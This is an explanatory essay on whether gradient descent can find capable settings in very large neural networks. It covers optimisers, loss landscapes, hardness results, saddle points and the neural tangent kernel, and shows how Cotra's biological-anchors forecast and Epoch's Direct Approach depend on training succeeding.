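# Can gradient descent find capable settings in very large neural networks, and what does the answer mean for AI timelines?

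## What it means for training to find a capable model

Gradient descent is the standard method for training artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models, image recognisers and game-playing systems. A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear operations. The adjustable numbers in this series are called parameters. Training starts from random values and changes them in small steps to improve the outputs. A parameter setting is one choice of values for all the parameters, and the same network can be useless at one setting and highly capable at another.

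Some forecasts of advanced AI assume that training can find capable settings. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI able to speed up economic growth about tenfold. Most of its estimates assume that methods close to those of 2020 would find such settings, given a large enough network and enough data. Cotra also named the ways this assumption could fail, and understanding them requires knowing what a training step does.

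### Loss, gradient and batch

Training needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a network that predicts quantities, the loss is often the average squared difference between the outputs and the correct answers. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next word. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one quarter gives 1.39, and certainty gives zero.

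Trying settings at random does not get far. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) calculate in *Mathematics of Data Science* that covering a cube with points 0.01 apart takes 10 billion points in only five dimensions. Cotra's central guess for a transformative model is about 300 trillion parameters, each of which is a dimension. Gradient descent avoids the enumeration by using calculus to find each parameter's slope, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone rose slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, and a small enough move of every parameter against its own slope lowers the loss. Computing all the slopes takes about as much work as computing the loss itself, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, give as the reason gradient descent is efficient.

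A network with two parameters can show the whole procedure. Its output for an input x is wx + b, where w is a weight and b is a bias. In the two training examples, input 1 should give 3 and input 2 should give 5. The setting w = 2, b = 1 fits both exactly, but training starts at w = 0, b = 0. Both outputs are then 0, the errors (output minus correct answer) are −3 and −5, and the loss is (9 + 25)/2 = 17.

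With two examples, the slope for w is the sum of each error times its input, (−3 × 1) + (−5 × 2) = −13. The slope for b is the sum of the errors, −8. Both are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss. Each slope is multiplied by the learning rate, here 0.1, to get the size of the change, so w rises by 1.3 and b by 0.8. The outputs become 2.1 and 3.4, and the loss drops to 1.685. Two more such steps give the rest of the table.

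| Step | w | b | Slope for w | Slope for b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −13 | −8 | 17 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | −4.1 | −2.5 | 1.685 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.05 | −1.30 | −0.77 | 0.169 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 1.127 | −0.42 | −0.23 | 0.019 |

Three steps of gradient descent remove almost 99.9% of the loss. By the eighth step the loss is 0.0023, and each further step removes only about 3% of what remains. Progress slows because the loss is steep in one direction across the (w, b) plane and nearly flat in another, and a learning rate small enough to be stable in the steep direction is too small to make fast progress in the flat one.

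These steps used every training example, which is impossible at scale. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), far too many to process before each small step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore estimates the gradient from a batch, a small random sample of the data. In the example, a batch with only the first data point gives slopes of −6 and −6, and a batch with only the second gives −20 and −10. These average to −13 and −8, the full gradient, so the estimates are right on average although each one is wrong. From the starting point, a step using the first batch gives a loss of 6.74, and a step using the second happens to land exactly on the answer. A step on a noisy estimate can also raise the loss. The saving in computation has still been worth the noise. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale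 Machine Learning*, give SGD the central role in the field and observe that conventional gradient-based techniques typically falter there.

### Momentum, Adam and "simple variants"

Most large training runs use a modified form of SGD. In the rules below, θ is the parameter setting, g the batch gradient, η the learning rate and t the step number.

| Method | What happens at each step |
|---|---|
| SGD | θ ← θ − ηg |
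| Momentum | u ← μu − ηg, then θ ← θ + u |
| Adam | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², then θ ← θ − α·m′/(√v′ + ε), where m′ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v′ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ) |

Momentum adds a velocity u that carries over a fraction μ of the previous step. Bandeira and colleagues put the usual value of μ between 0.9 and 0.99. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, μ = 0.9 builds up to steps ten times as long as plain SGD's, which speeds up progress along the slow, flat direction in the example. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the contributions largely cancel.

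Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v). Both start at zero, so they are too small at first, and dividing them by 1 − βᵗ corrects this. Kingma and Ba suggest α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε only prevents division by zero. On the first step, m′ equals g and √v′ equals the size of g, so every parameter moves by almost exactly α whatever its slope. In the example, Adam with α = 0.1 would move w and b by the same 0.1, although their slopes are −13 and −8. Later, a parameter whose gradient is consistent keeps moving by about α per step, while one whose gradient is mostly noise moves less. The textbook *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) describes Adam as combining momentum with RMSprop, an older technique that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient.

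Adam fits Cotra's phrase "simple variants of SGD", which she used for the methods behind the successes she had seen by 2020. Like SGD, it gets information about the loss only from the batch gradient and moves a short distance at each step. It does not measure curvature in full, as Newton's method does with a matrix that has an entry for every pair of parameters, and it does not compare distant settings. Adam can be much faster than SGD, but it has no other information to use where the slopes vanish or lead somewhere bad. Theory also does not settle whether Adam will reach a good setting. Kingma and Ba offered a convergence proof for convex losses, those shaped like a single bowl, but said that it does not extend to neural networks, for which they relied on experiments. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found an error in the convex proof and gave convex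 examples on which Adam fails to converge. Adaptive methods of this type have since become standard tools, and *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) attributes Adam's popularity to default settings that work well across many kinds of problem.

### The loss landscape

If we plot the loss in the two-parameter example as a height above the (w, b) plane, we get a bowl. In the loss landscape of a larger network, the loss is still the height, and there is one horizontal direction for each parameter. On a bowl, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate is guaranteed to bring the loss within a constant divided by k of its lowest possible value after k steps.

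Networks with several layers generally have no such bowl. Their landscapes can contain local minima, where no nearby setting has a lower loss, though a distant one may be far better. They can also contain saddle points, where all slopes are zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Bandeira and colleagues prove a weaker result for smooth landscapes of this kind, that with small enough steps the loss never rises and the slopes shrink towards zero. Any setting that the process converges to therefore has zero slope in every direction, but the theorem does not establish how low the loss is there.

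One change to the example can make training fail. If the output passes through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero, the network computes max(0, wx + b). The setting w = 2, b = 1 still fits both data points perfectly, and gradient descent still heads towards it from w = 0.5, b = 0. From w = −1, b = −1, it never moves. There, wx + b is negative for both data points, so both outputs are 0, and a slight change to either parameter leaves them at 0. Every slope is therefore zero, and the loss stays at 17. Batches do not help, because each data point on its own also gives a zero slope. Momentum and Adam do not help either, because they accumulate slopes and every slope is zero. The example shows that training can miss a perfect setting even in a network with two parameters, though a network with millions of such units and random starting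 values is much harder to stall.

### Four separate questions

The claim that a big enough neural network could do some task may mean that a capable setting exists, that gradient descent can reach it, that it works on new data, or that someone can afford the search. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2024) divide their subject into approximation, optimisation and statistical learning, which correspond to the first three meanings. A forecaster also has to consider the cost of the search.

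In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer (a single layer of units between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, provided it has enough units. Universal approximation theorems like this one show that good settings exist, not that training can find them, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that neural networks can learn anything. Cybenko's proof assumes that some continuous function cannot be approximated and derives a contradiction, so it never constructs the network. As Bandeira and colleagues point out, it supplies neither the weights nor the number of units. For broad classes of functions, the required number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, however the network is constructed. The theorem therefore guarantees a good setting in some network, possibly an absurdly large one,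 but leaves open whether the network somebody is about to train contains one.

The stalled ReLU unit is an example of a reachability problem. Optimisation error is the difference between the loss at which training ends and the lowest loss the same network could achieve. It is 17 in the stalled run, and it was 0.019 after three steps of the successful run. Finding the best setting for even a single ReLU unit with squared loss is NP-hard, according to course notes from the University of British Columbia (UBC). This means that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time. However, that result is about the worst cases, and the data that people train on may be nothing like them.

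A setting can also fit the training examples and be wrong everywhere else. The line 2x + 1 passes through both data points in the example, and so does the curve 2x + 1 + c(x − 1)(x − 2) for any value of c. Both therefore have the same training loss, but at x = 3 the line gives 7 and the curve gives 7 + 2c, which can be any number. So "capable" has to mean more than "low loss". It refers to what the model does on tasks that were not in its training data.

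Finally, the computation a search needs is the number of steps multiplied by the arithmetic in each step. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A search that is certain to succeed is still useless in practice if it needs more FLOP than anyone can buy.

### Cotra's two worries

Cotra discussed the doubt about gradient descent when she asked why a transformative model might need more computation than her highest estimate for a roughly brain-sized network. She gave two possible reasons and said both could apply.

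One possibility is that optimisation techniques are "fundamentally limited". In that case SGD would fail to find a transformative model even if the search space contained one, perhaps because there are "astronomically many bad local minima" and any search would probably get stuck in one. This is a strong claim because it covers SGD and every alternative that researchers could design with a few years of effort, so one workable new optimiser would refute it.

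She also worries that gradient descent would find a transformative model at some scale, but only with far more compute than estimated. The model might have to be many orders of magnitude larger than the human brain, or need orders of magnitude more than ten data points per parameter.

In terms of the four questions, she was separating whether training can reach a capable model from how much computation that takes. In practice, the loss should level off if training is stuck, however much computation is added, and keep falling slowly if training just needs more computation. The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Repeated random restarts would eventually get the stalled ReLU unit to train, and if one start in a thousand escaped the bad minima of a large network, getting stuck would amount to needing about a thousand times as much computation. The distinction holds only with something like Cotra's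 "astronomically many", because then no feasible number of restarts would help.

Cotra saw no strong reason to be confident in either possibility. Simple variants of SGD had already produced models with many useful behaviours, and she singled out language modelling as a likely part of transformative work. Models had not yet clearly shown that they could pick up new skills quickly, but she thought it plausible that they were just too small. The argument is reasonable but limited, because it rests on tasks where training had worked and her worry was about tasks that nobody had yet been able to try.

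Her forecast treats computation as a key bottleneck, according to a summary of the report by the research institute Epoch AI, so it ties the arrival of transformative AI to when enough computation becomes affordable. If gradient descent cannot use that computation to find a capable setting, the forecast date has no basis. If it can, but needs more computation than the forecast assumes, the date becomes later by however long the extra computation takes to become affordable.

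## Where the biological-anchors forecast relies on gradient descent

Cotra assumes that gradient descent works, both in her formula for training computation and in the probabilities she gave to hypotheses about how much computation would be enough.

### The training-compute formula

The formula has four factors:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the arithmetic the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. For a model that reads text, a subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, however fast the hardware runs. P is the number of parameters, and K × Pᵅ is the number of data points that training needs (α here is an exponent, unrelated to the α in Adam). H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in one data point. Epoch AI describes it as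 roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. One word is enough for a next-word predictor, while Cotra assumes an hour for a model that has to learn unfamiliar video games.

Her central value for F is 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. She puts the human brain at about 10¹⁵ and adds a factor of ten because artificial designs may be less efficient. To get from F to the parameter count P, she notes that typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Human speech, reading and reaction times suggest that a transformative model would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with F = 10¹⁶ would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She settles on a ratio of about 30, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain's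 synapses.

The exponent α is about 0.8, so a network with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 times the data. K is about 1,700 in the report's own example, the video-game learner. With 3 billion parameters, F = 10¹¹ and H = 3,600 seconds, the formula gives 65 billion data points and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (The printed working has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but the result matches 3 billion.)

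| Factor | Central value | What it takes for granted about training |
|---|---|---|
| F, FLOP per subjective second | 10¹⁶ | Nothing |
| P, parameters | 3 × 10¹⁴ | A network of this size has a transformative setting |
| H, subjective seconds per data point | 32 seconds, 8.8 hours or 1 year | SGD can learn from one useful signal per horizon |
| K and α, which give the number of data points | 1,700 and 0.8 | SGD finds the setting, and its need for data grows as it has in existing networks |

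The forecast relies on gradient descent mainly through K and α. Cotra based her estimate of data requirements on machine learning theory and on experience with existing networks, which SGD had trained well. A run that stalls, like the ReLU unit that never moved, has no data requirement to record, because no amount of data gets it to the target. The formula therefore estimates what a successful search requires and has no term for the chance that the search fails.

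A larger α in the formula can represent a less efficient search. Jacob Hilton pointed out such a change in a comment on a post by nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The newer scaling results in the linked paper suggested that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which means α = 1. If a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current ones, raising α from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the computation by 100,000 to the power 0.2, which is ten. Raising it from 0.8 to 1.2 would multiply the computation by a hundred. Either change increases the computation needed for training, but under the formula SGD still finds the setting.

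### The hypotheses and their weights

Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon length, H, and thought any value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. She divided this range into three neural network hypotheses, which share the same assumptions about F, P, K and α. Each covers a factor of 1,000 in horizon length, with probability spread evenly on a log scale. The table lists them with her other hypotheses, in order of training compute.

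| Hypothesis | What determines the training computation | Median FLOP | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁷ | 5% | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | H from 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% | 25% |
| Genome anchor | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 35% |
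| Medium-horizon neural network | H from 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 65% |
| Long-horizon neural network | H from 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁸ | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution anchor | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | More than any hypothesis predicts | – | 10% | 100% |

These probabilities come from Cotra's text. Some secondary accounts differ. For example, Epoch AI's summary gives 15%, 30% and 20% for short, medium and long horizons. These still add up to 65%, so the total for "long horizon or cheaper" stays at 80%, but short horizons get less of the probability and long horizons get more.

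Before weighting the anchors, Cotra lowered the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since somebody would probably have built a transformative model if those amounts were enough. She ruled out anything below about 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program. She made progressively smaller reductions from 10²³ to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changed the other distributions.

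The demand on gradient descent increases with the horizon. With the central values, K × Pᵅ is about 650 trillion data points under all three neural network hypotheses. If a data point lasts 32 seconds, SGD gets feedback on a timescale close to that of existing training problems. If it lasts a year, SGD has to learn from 650 trillion subjective years of experience, and Cotra still assumes that the data requirement grows with network size as it does for existing models. She takes such horizons seriously mainly because natural selection worked with generations of months or years. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of the report for lay readers, says the report's technical reviewers found the treatment of task length the most contentious part of the analysis.

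### Working through the short-horizon case

The formula can be checked against the short-horizon median:

1. 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters to the power 0.8 is 3.8 × 10¹¹.
2. Multiplying by K = 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or about two per parameter.
3. At 32 subjective seconds each, that is 2.1 × 10¹⁶ subjective seconds.
4. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, training takes about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

Cotra reports a median of about 10³¹, which is 20 times lower, and does not explain the difference. Some of it looks like rounding. The three horizon ranges differ by factors of 1,000 and everything else is the same, so the medians should also differ by factors of about 1,000, but the reported ones differ by factors of 3,000 and 3,300. Medians of 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷ would have the right spacing, and 3 × 10³¹ is about halfway between 10³¹ and 10³² on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's summary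 gives 10³² for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long one, which would fit rounding the same numbers the other way.

That leaves a gap of about a factor of seven in all three cases, probably because of how Cotra combined her inputs. She gave F, P, H, K and α a probability distribution each and took the median of the combined result, rather than multiplying central values. The two methods give about the same answer if the distributions are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, but the combined median comes out lower if one of them is lopsided or if K is usually well below the 1,700 of the video-game example.

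The genome anchor suggests that K or F is more likely than α to be responsible for the gap. It uses the same formula with 400,000 times fewer parameters, and there the central values give about ten times the reported median. A lower α that explained a sevenfold gap at 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would explain only a threefold gap at the genome anchor's 750 million. Cutting off the low values cannot be the cause, since that raises medians. A factor of seven, or even 20, is small compared with the factor of ten million between the short-horizon and long-horizon medians.

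### The lifetime and genome anchors

The lifetime anchor starts from an estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP, based on a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, a figure she called somewhat arbitrary, and cutting off low values then raised the median from 10²⁷ to about 10²⁸. The hypothesis does not directly specify model size or training method. However, if a transformative model needs a brain-sized network, training would have to use data far more efficiently than SGD does. GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text and AlphaStar had played for about 10,000 lifetimes, and neither was close to transformative. SGD's data efficiency had also not improved dramatically in decades. Cotra therefore gave this anchor a weight of only 5%.

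The genome anchor keeps F at 10¹⁶ but reduces P to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, and perhaps researchers could search a similarly compact space. Horizons are long, from one to 32 subjective years, because evolution's feedback was slow. The small P still lowers the median to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, below the median for the medium-horizon network.

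Cotra was "quite skeptical" that researchers could design such an architecture within a few years. It would have to perform over 10 million FLOP per parameter per subjective second, whereas existing networks perform 1 to 100 per parameter each time they process an input. If that were easy, researchers would already have done it to save money.

Her other objection is that even if the compact space contained a transformative model, there was very little evidence that SGD could find it. The path to a good setting might be less direct, training might have to run much closer to convergence, or gradients might not be usable at all. She expected any of these problems to make data needs grow faster with parameter count than they do in ordinary networks. Her confidence in SGD therefore covers only large networks in which each parameter contributes a little, and she does not assume that having fewer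 dimensions to search makes the search easier.

Cotra found another reading of the genome anchor more convincing. An ordinary large network might need long-horizon experience for only a small part of what it learns, and the genome's size might indicate how small that part is. She was still somewhat sceptical, because this anchor implied that a model that learns video games as quickly as a person would have cost less than $3 million to train in 2020, and nobody had produced one despite various attempts.

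### The argument for 80%

The 80% in the table is Cotra's probability that the long-horizon hypothesis, or one that requires less computation, would work with 2020 algorithms. She considers the long-horizon hypothesis a cautious default. It assumes a model that uses ten times the brain's computation and is built much like existing networks, with data points that last months or years and no shortcuts such as human feedback on shorter steps. If even this hypothesis's estimate of the computation needed is too low, the likely reason is one or both of her two worries about gradient descent, though she was not confident in either.

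Cotra suggested that existing models were just too small to pick up new skills quickly, and she also estimated what a large enough model would cost. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the video-game learner would cost about $200 million, so she was not surprised that nobody had built something with so little commercial value. More generally, her comparison with animal brains implied that the models of the time should be substantially less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which did not obviously conflict with what people observed.

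None of this does much to establish the 80%, because the small models of 2020 would have looked the same if SGD had a limit that appeared only in much larger networks or on much longer tasks. The number comes from a judgement about where the burden of proof lies, and Cotra could see someone else putting it closer to one third, though not much lower. If we accept one third and proportionally shrink the five hypotheses that require less compute than the evolution anchor, the three neural network hypotheses fall from a combined 65% to 27%, and two thirds of the total probability goes to the evolution anchor or to requirements above it.

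In Cotra's own version, that remainder is 20%. It covers both the case where gradient descent fails and the case where it works but needs more computation than the long-horizon estimate, so the chance of outright failure is lower than 20%. Half of the remainder goes to the evolution anchor, which applies if the available methods are less efficient than the other hypotheses assume SGD to be. She thought that as much computation as evolution used would very probably be enough. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than she estimated animal brains performed in one second of evolutionary history, yet it could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons. She gave a 10% chance that even evolution's computation would be too little, and considered 25% defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50% or more.

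### What "2020 algorithms" means

These amounts all refer to a hypothetical project in 2020, with that year's architectures and algorithms and roughly two to five years to design a training run. The 80% is therefore a probability about 2020 methods, not about whether gradient descent will ever produce transformative AI. Even if it is too high for those methods, a later change to the architecture, the data or the optimiser could make the search succeed.

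For later years, Cotra lowers the requirement as algorithms improve. In Epoch AI's account, efficiency doubles every two to three years up to a cap that depends on the hypothesis. The model thus treats algorithmic progress as reducing the compute needed by a search that already works, and has little room for a discovery that makes a failing search work. If the 2020 requirement exceeds the evolution anchor, Cotra assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century, an assumption she calls somewhat conservative.

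Karnofsky takes seriously the objection that modern methods cannot learn everything people can, however large the model. He replies that the forecast covers decades, so it would be too optimistic only if researchers could not make the missing breakthroughs in that time, even with far more money and talent in the field. This is a good reply to somebody who thinks gradient descent needs improvement, but it changes the question from whether 2020 methods would have worked to how quickly researchers fix what doesn't work.

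### The same assumption in Epoch's Direct Approach

Later forecasts have dropped the brain as a reference point and kept the reliance on training. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, object that Cotra's anchors spread the requirement over more than 20 orders of magnitude and that models of this type make no intermediate predictions to test. Their alternative, the Direct Approach, starts from a scaling law, a fitted formula for the loss of a language model:

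Loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, a and b are constants. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. Barnett and Besiroglu took the formula and its constants from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022).

The method estimates how close to E the loss must get before an expert cannot tell the model's writing from a person's. The distance above E measures how much evidence each token gives, on average, about whether the model or a person wrote it. If the distance is 0.01, an ideal judge needs about 180 tokens to be 90% sure. Human judges miss most of this evidence. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a forecast built on the method, uses a median guess that they need 53 times as many tokens, or about 9,300 here. An average scientific paper has about 5,600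 tokens, so a language model at that distance from E could usually pass for a scientist over a whole paper. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model people cannot distinguish from an expert is at least as competent as the expert. The scaling law then gives the N and D that bring the loss low enough, and training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

Such a fit uses only losses that training runs reached, so the curve already includes optimisation error at the tested sizes. The method needs training to stay on this curve far outside the tested range, but it does not need gradient descent to find the best possible setting. With the exponents that Epoch AI uses, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, reducing both the parameter and data terms of the loss tenfold takes about 870 times the parameters and 3,700 times the data, or roughly three million times the computation. Barnett and Besiroglu state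 that they assume the law holds over many more orders of magnitude. They call their estimate an upper bound because there may be ways to automate a task that take less computation than perfect imitation. The bound fails if larger networks become harder to optimise and the loss stops following the curve.

Epoch AI's interactive model compares the requirement with projected effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Its default settings gave a 57% probability of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI presented these figures as an extrapolation of trends, not as its authors' overall view. The simulation varies the constants in the scaling law, including both exponents, but keeps its form fixed. It therefore allows for uncertainty about how quickly the loss falls as networks grow, but includes nothing like Cotra's 10% for "none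 of these".

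## Why gradient descent rarely gets stuck in very large networks

Long before Cotra worried about "astronomically many bad local minima", computer scientists feared that training was hopelessly hard even for tiny networks. In the late 1980s, Blum and Rivest studied one such network in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*. It takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and has two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and switches on if the sum passes a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights and thresholds fit a given list of examples is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for every list would also give fast methods for the travelling salesman problem and many others for which nobody has found one.

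### What a worst-case result covers

The proof turns a puzzle called set splitting into training data. In the puzzle, the player divides some items into two groups so that no listed subset falls entirely within one group. Suppose the items are 1, 2 and 3 and the listed subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The items become the inputs 100, 010 and 001, which the network must label "−". The subsets become the inputs 110 and 011, which it must label "+". The input 000 also gets a "+".

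Putting item 2 in one group and items 1 and 3 in the other solves the puzzle, and this solution can be translated into weights. One hidden unit switches on when 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ > −½, the other when −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ > −½, and the output is "+" only when both are on. With these weights, the network classifies all six examples correctly. Any weights that fit the examples in this way also give a valid division of the items, and six extra examples rule out other ways of combining the hidden units. A training method that always succeeded quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

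The theorem does not show how often photographs or text resemble the encoded puzzles in its proof, and it concerns only a perfect fit by one fixed network. Training is still NP-complete in a variant whose output unit computes "exactly one of the two". But Blum and Rivest show that a single unit can fit the same data if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, and that linear programming finds its weights efficiently. With 100 original inputs, this unit needs 5,050 inputs in total. Extra size does not always help, because training remains NP-complete even with n² hidden units for n inputs if the output unit has to compute "all of them are on".

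Training is also hard in the worst case with modern units. For the single ReLU mentioned earlier, *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves hardness by encoding another puzzle, set cover, in the data. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) extends hardness to ReLU networks with a fixed number of inputs, but notes that approximate training is arguably often enough in practice. No method handles every case, so if training usually works, the reason must be the data, the size of the networks or the modest accuracy that people need.

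### Saddle points and curvature

Gradient descent can stop only where every slope is zero. Whether it can get stuck at such a point depends on the curvature there, which is the rate at which the slope changes along a direction. The function 5x² − y² has zero slope at x = y = 0, where it curves up along x and down along y, so the point is a saddle. For a network with n parameters, the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, gives n perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature. If all n curvatures are positive, the point is a local minimum, but if even one is negative, the network's error decreases along that direction.

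Suppose gradient descent minimizes the loss 5x² − y², starting at x = 1, y = 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.05. Each step halves x and increases y by 10%. After ten steps the loss is within 0.00001 of zero and training appears to have finished. The loss does not fall to −0.01 until step 49, but by step 73 it is below −1. The saddle at x = 0, y = 0 slows gradient descent but would trap it only if y started at exactly 0, which is very unlikely with random starting values. Newton's method, which divides each slope by its curvature, does worse here because it jumps to the saddle in one step from any starting point.

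A simple calculation suggests that saddles vastly outnumber minima. If each of n directions were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, all n would curve up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. That is one quarter for n = 2 and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for n = 100. Real curvatures are not independent, because they all come from the same data and parameters. If all 100 always had the same sign, the probability would be one half. The chance of curving up also depends on the loss. If it were 99% for each direction, 100 independent directions would all curve up 37% of the time.

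*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) uses a result from statistical physics instead of treating the sign of each curvature as a coin flip. For random Gaussian functions of many variables, the curvatures at a zero-slope point follow a semicircular distribution whose centre depends on the function's value there. Many curvatures are negative where the value is high, and all are positive near the global minimum. Almost all zero-slope points far above the global minimum are therefore saddles, and local minima tend to have values close to it.

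To test this on neural networks, they trained a small network on shrunken images of digits and objects, and found saddles using Newton's method, which tends to converge to them. Saddles with higher error had a larger share of downward directions, as the theory predicts. The curvatures did not follow the semicircle exactly, and many were close to zero, so the saddles lie on plateaus where training is slow. This evidence is direct, but it comes from a very small network, and Newton's method may not find the same points that SGD reaches.

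Anna Choromanska and colleagues made a similar argument for ReLU networks with many layers in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014). They matched the training loss to the energy of a spin glass, a physical model of a magnet with random interactions, with the network's weights as the spins. Physicists had already worked out how many zero-slope points a spin glass has at each energy. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) calls the assumptions needed for this match very strong. Two of them, independent variables and redundant parameters, remain unverified for practical architectures, according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026). *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) states that the assumptions "do not hold". The assumptions make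 the loss a random Gaussian function, so the argument largely assumes the landscape it is meant to explain.

Deep linear networks have several layers but no non-linear operations. For these networks, it can be proved without random landscapes that every local minimum of the squared loss is a global one, even though the loss is not bowl-shaped, because the weights of different layers multiply each other. Training can still be slow. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight per layer, and an input of 1 should give 1. When all the weights are 0, every slope is zero and the squared error is 1. Raising every weight to 0.1 lowers the error by about 0.02 with two layers, but by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ with ten. With three or more layers, the curvature at the starting point is also zero in every direction, so the Hessian doesn't show which direction lowers the error either.

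Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, found the same problem in tree-shaped non-linear models. They proved that these models have no bad local minima among settings of minimum norm (roughly, those with no needlessly large weights). For some targets, however, the saddles become exponentially flatter as the number of inputs grows, so gradient descent may take too long even when there are no bad local minima.

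### The neural tangent kernel

Theorists have proved that gradient descent reaches the lowest training loss in extremely wide networks, which have very many units in each layer. Some of these proofs use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018.

The kernel is a table with an entry for every pair of training examples. To get an entry, we take the slope of the network's output with respect to each parameter, multiply its values at the two examples and add up the products. The entry measures how much a training step on one example moves the output for the other. In the earlier two-parameter example, the output wx + b has slope x with respect to w and slope 1 with respect to b, so the entry for inputs x and x′ is xx′ + 1. Inputs 1 and 2 give this table:

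| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Input 1** | 2 | 3 |
| **Input 2** | 3 | 5 |

The kernel's eigenvalues, 6.85 and 0.146, determine the speed of training. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies one combination of the two errors by 1 − 0.685 = 0.315 and another by 1 − 0.0146 = 0.985. The loss depends on squared errors, so each step multiplies its two parts by 0.099 and 0.971. The first steps in the example therefore removed about 90% of the loss each, and later steps only about 3%. If the kernel is fixed, its eigenvalues are positive and the learning rate is small enough, the training loss falls towards zero from any start.

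The kernel of wx + b never changes, because the output is linear in w and b. The kernel of an ordinary network changes as its parameters move, but it changes less in a wider network. Suppose m hidden units feed the output and the network divides their sum by √m. Moving one weight by a small amount then changes the output by about 1/√m times that amount. If all m weights move by c/√m in directions that push the output the same way, the output changes by m × (1/√m) × (c/√m) = c. With 10,000 units, each weight needs to move only 0.01 to change the output by 1. As m grows, the network can fit the data while every weight stays close to its starting value, so the kernel stays almost fixed.

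The kernel is exactly constant only at infinite width, but Simon Du and colleagues, among others, proved versions of the result for finite networks. These proofs require very wide networks, and even wider ones when training examples are close together. In the small example, moving the second input from 2 to 1.01 reduces the lower eigenvalue from 0.146 to about 0.000025. This makes training thousands of times slower in the corresponding direction, and a smaller change in the kernel could bring the eigenvalue to zero.

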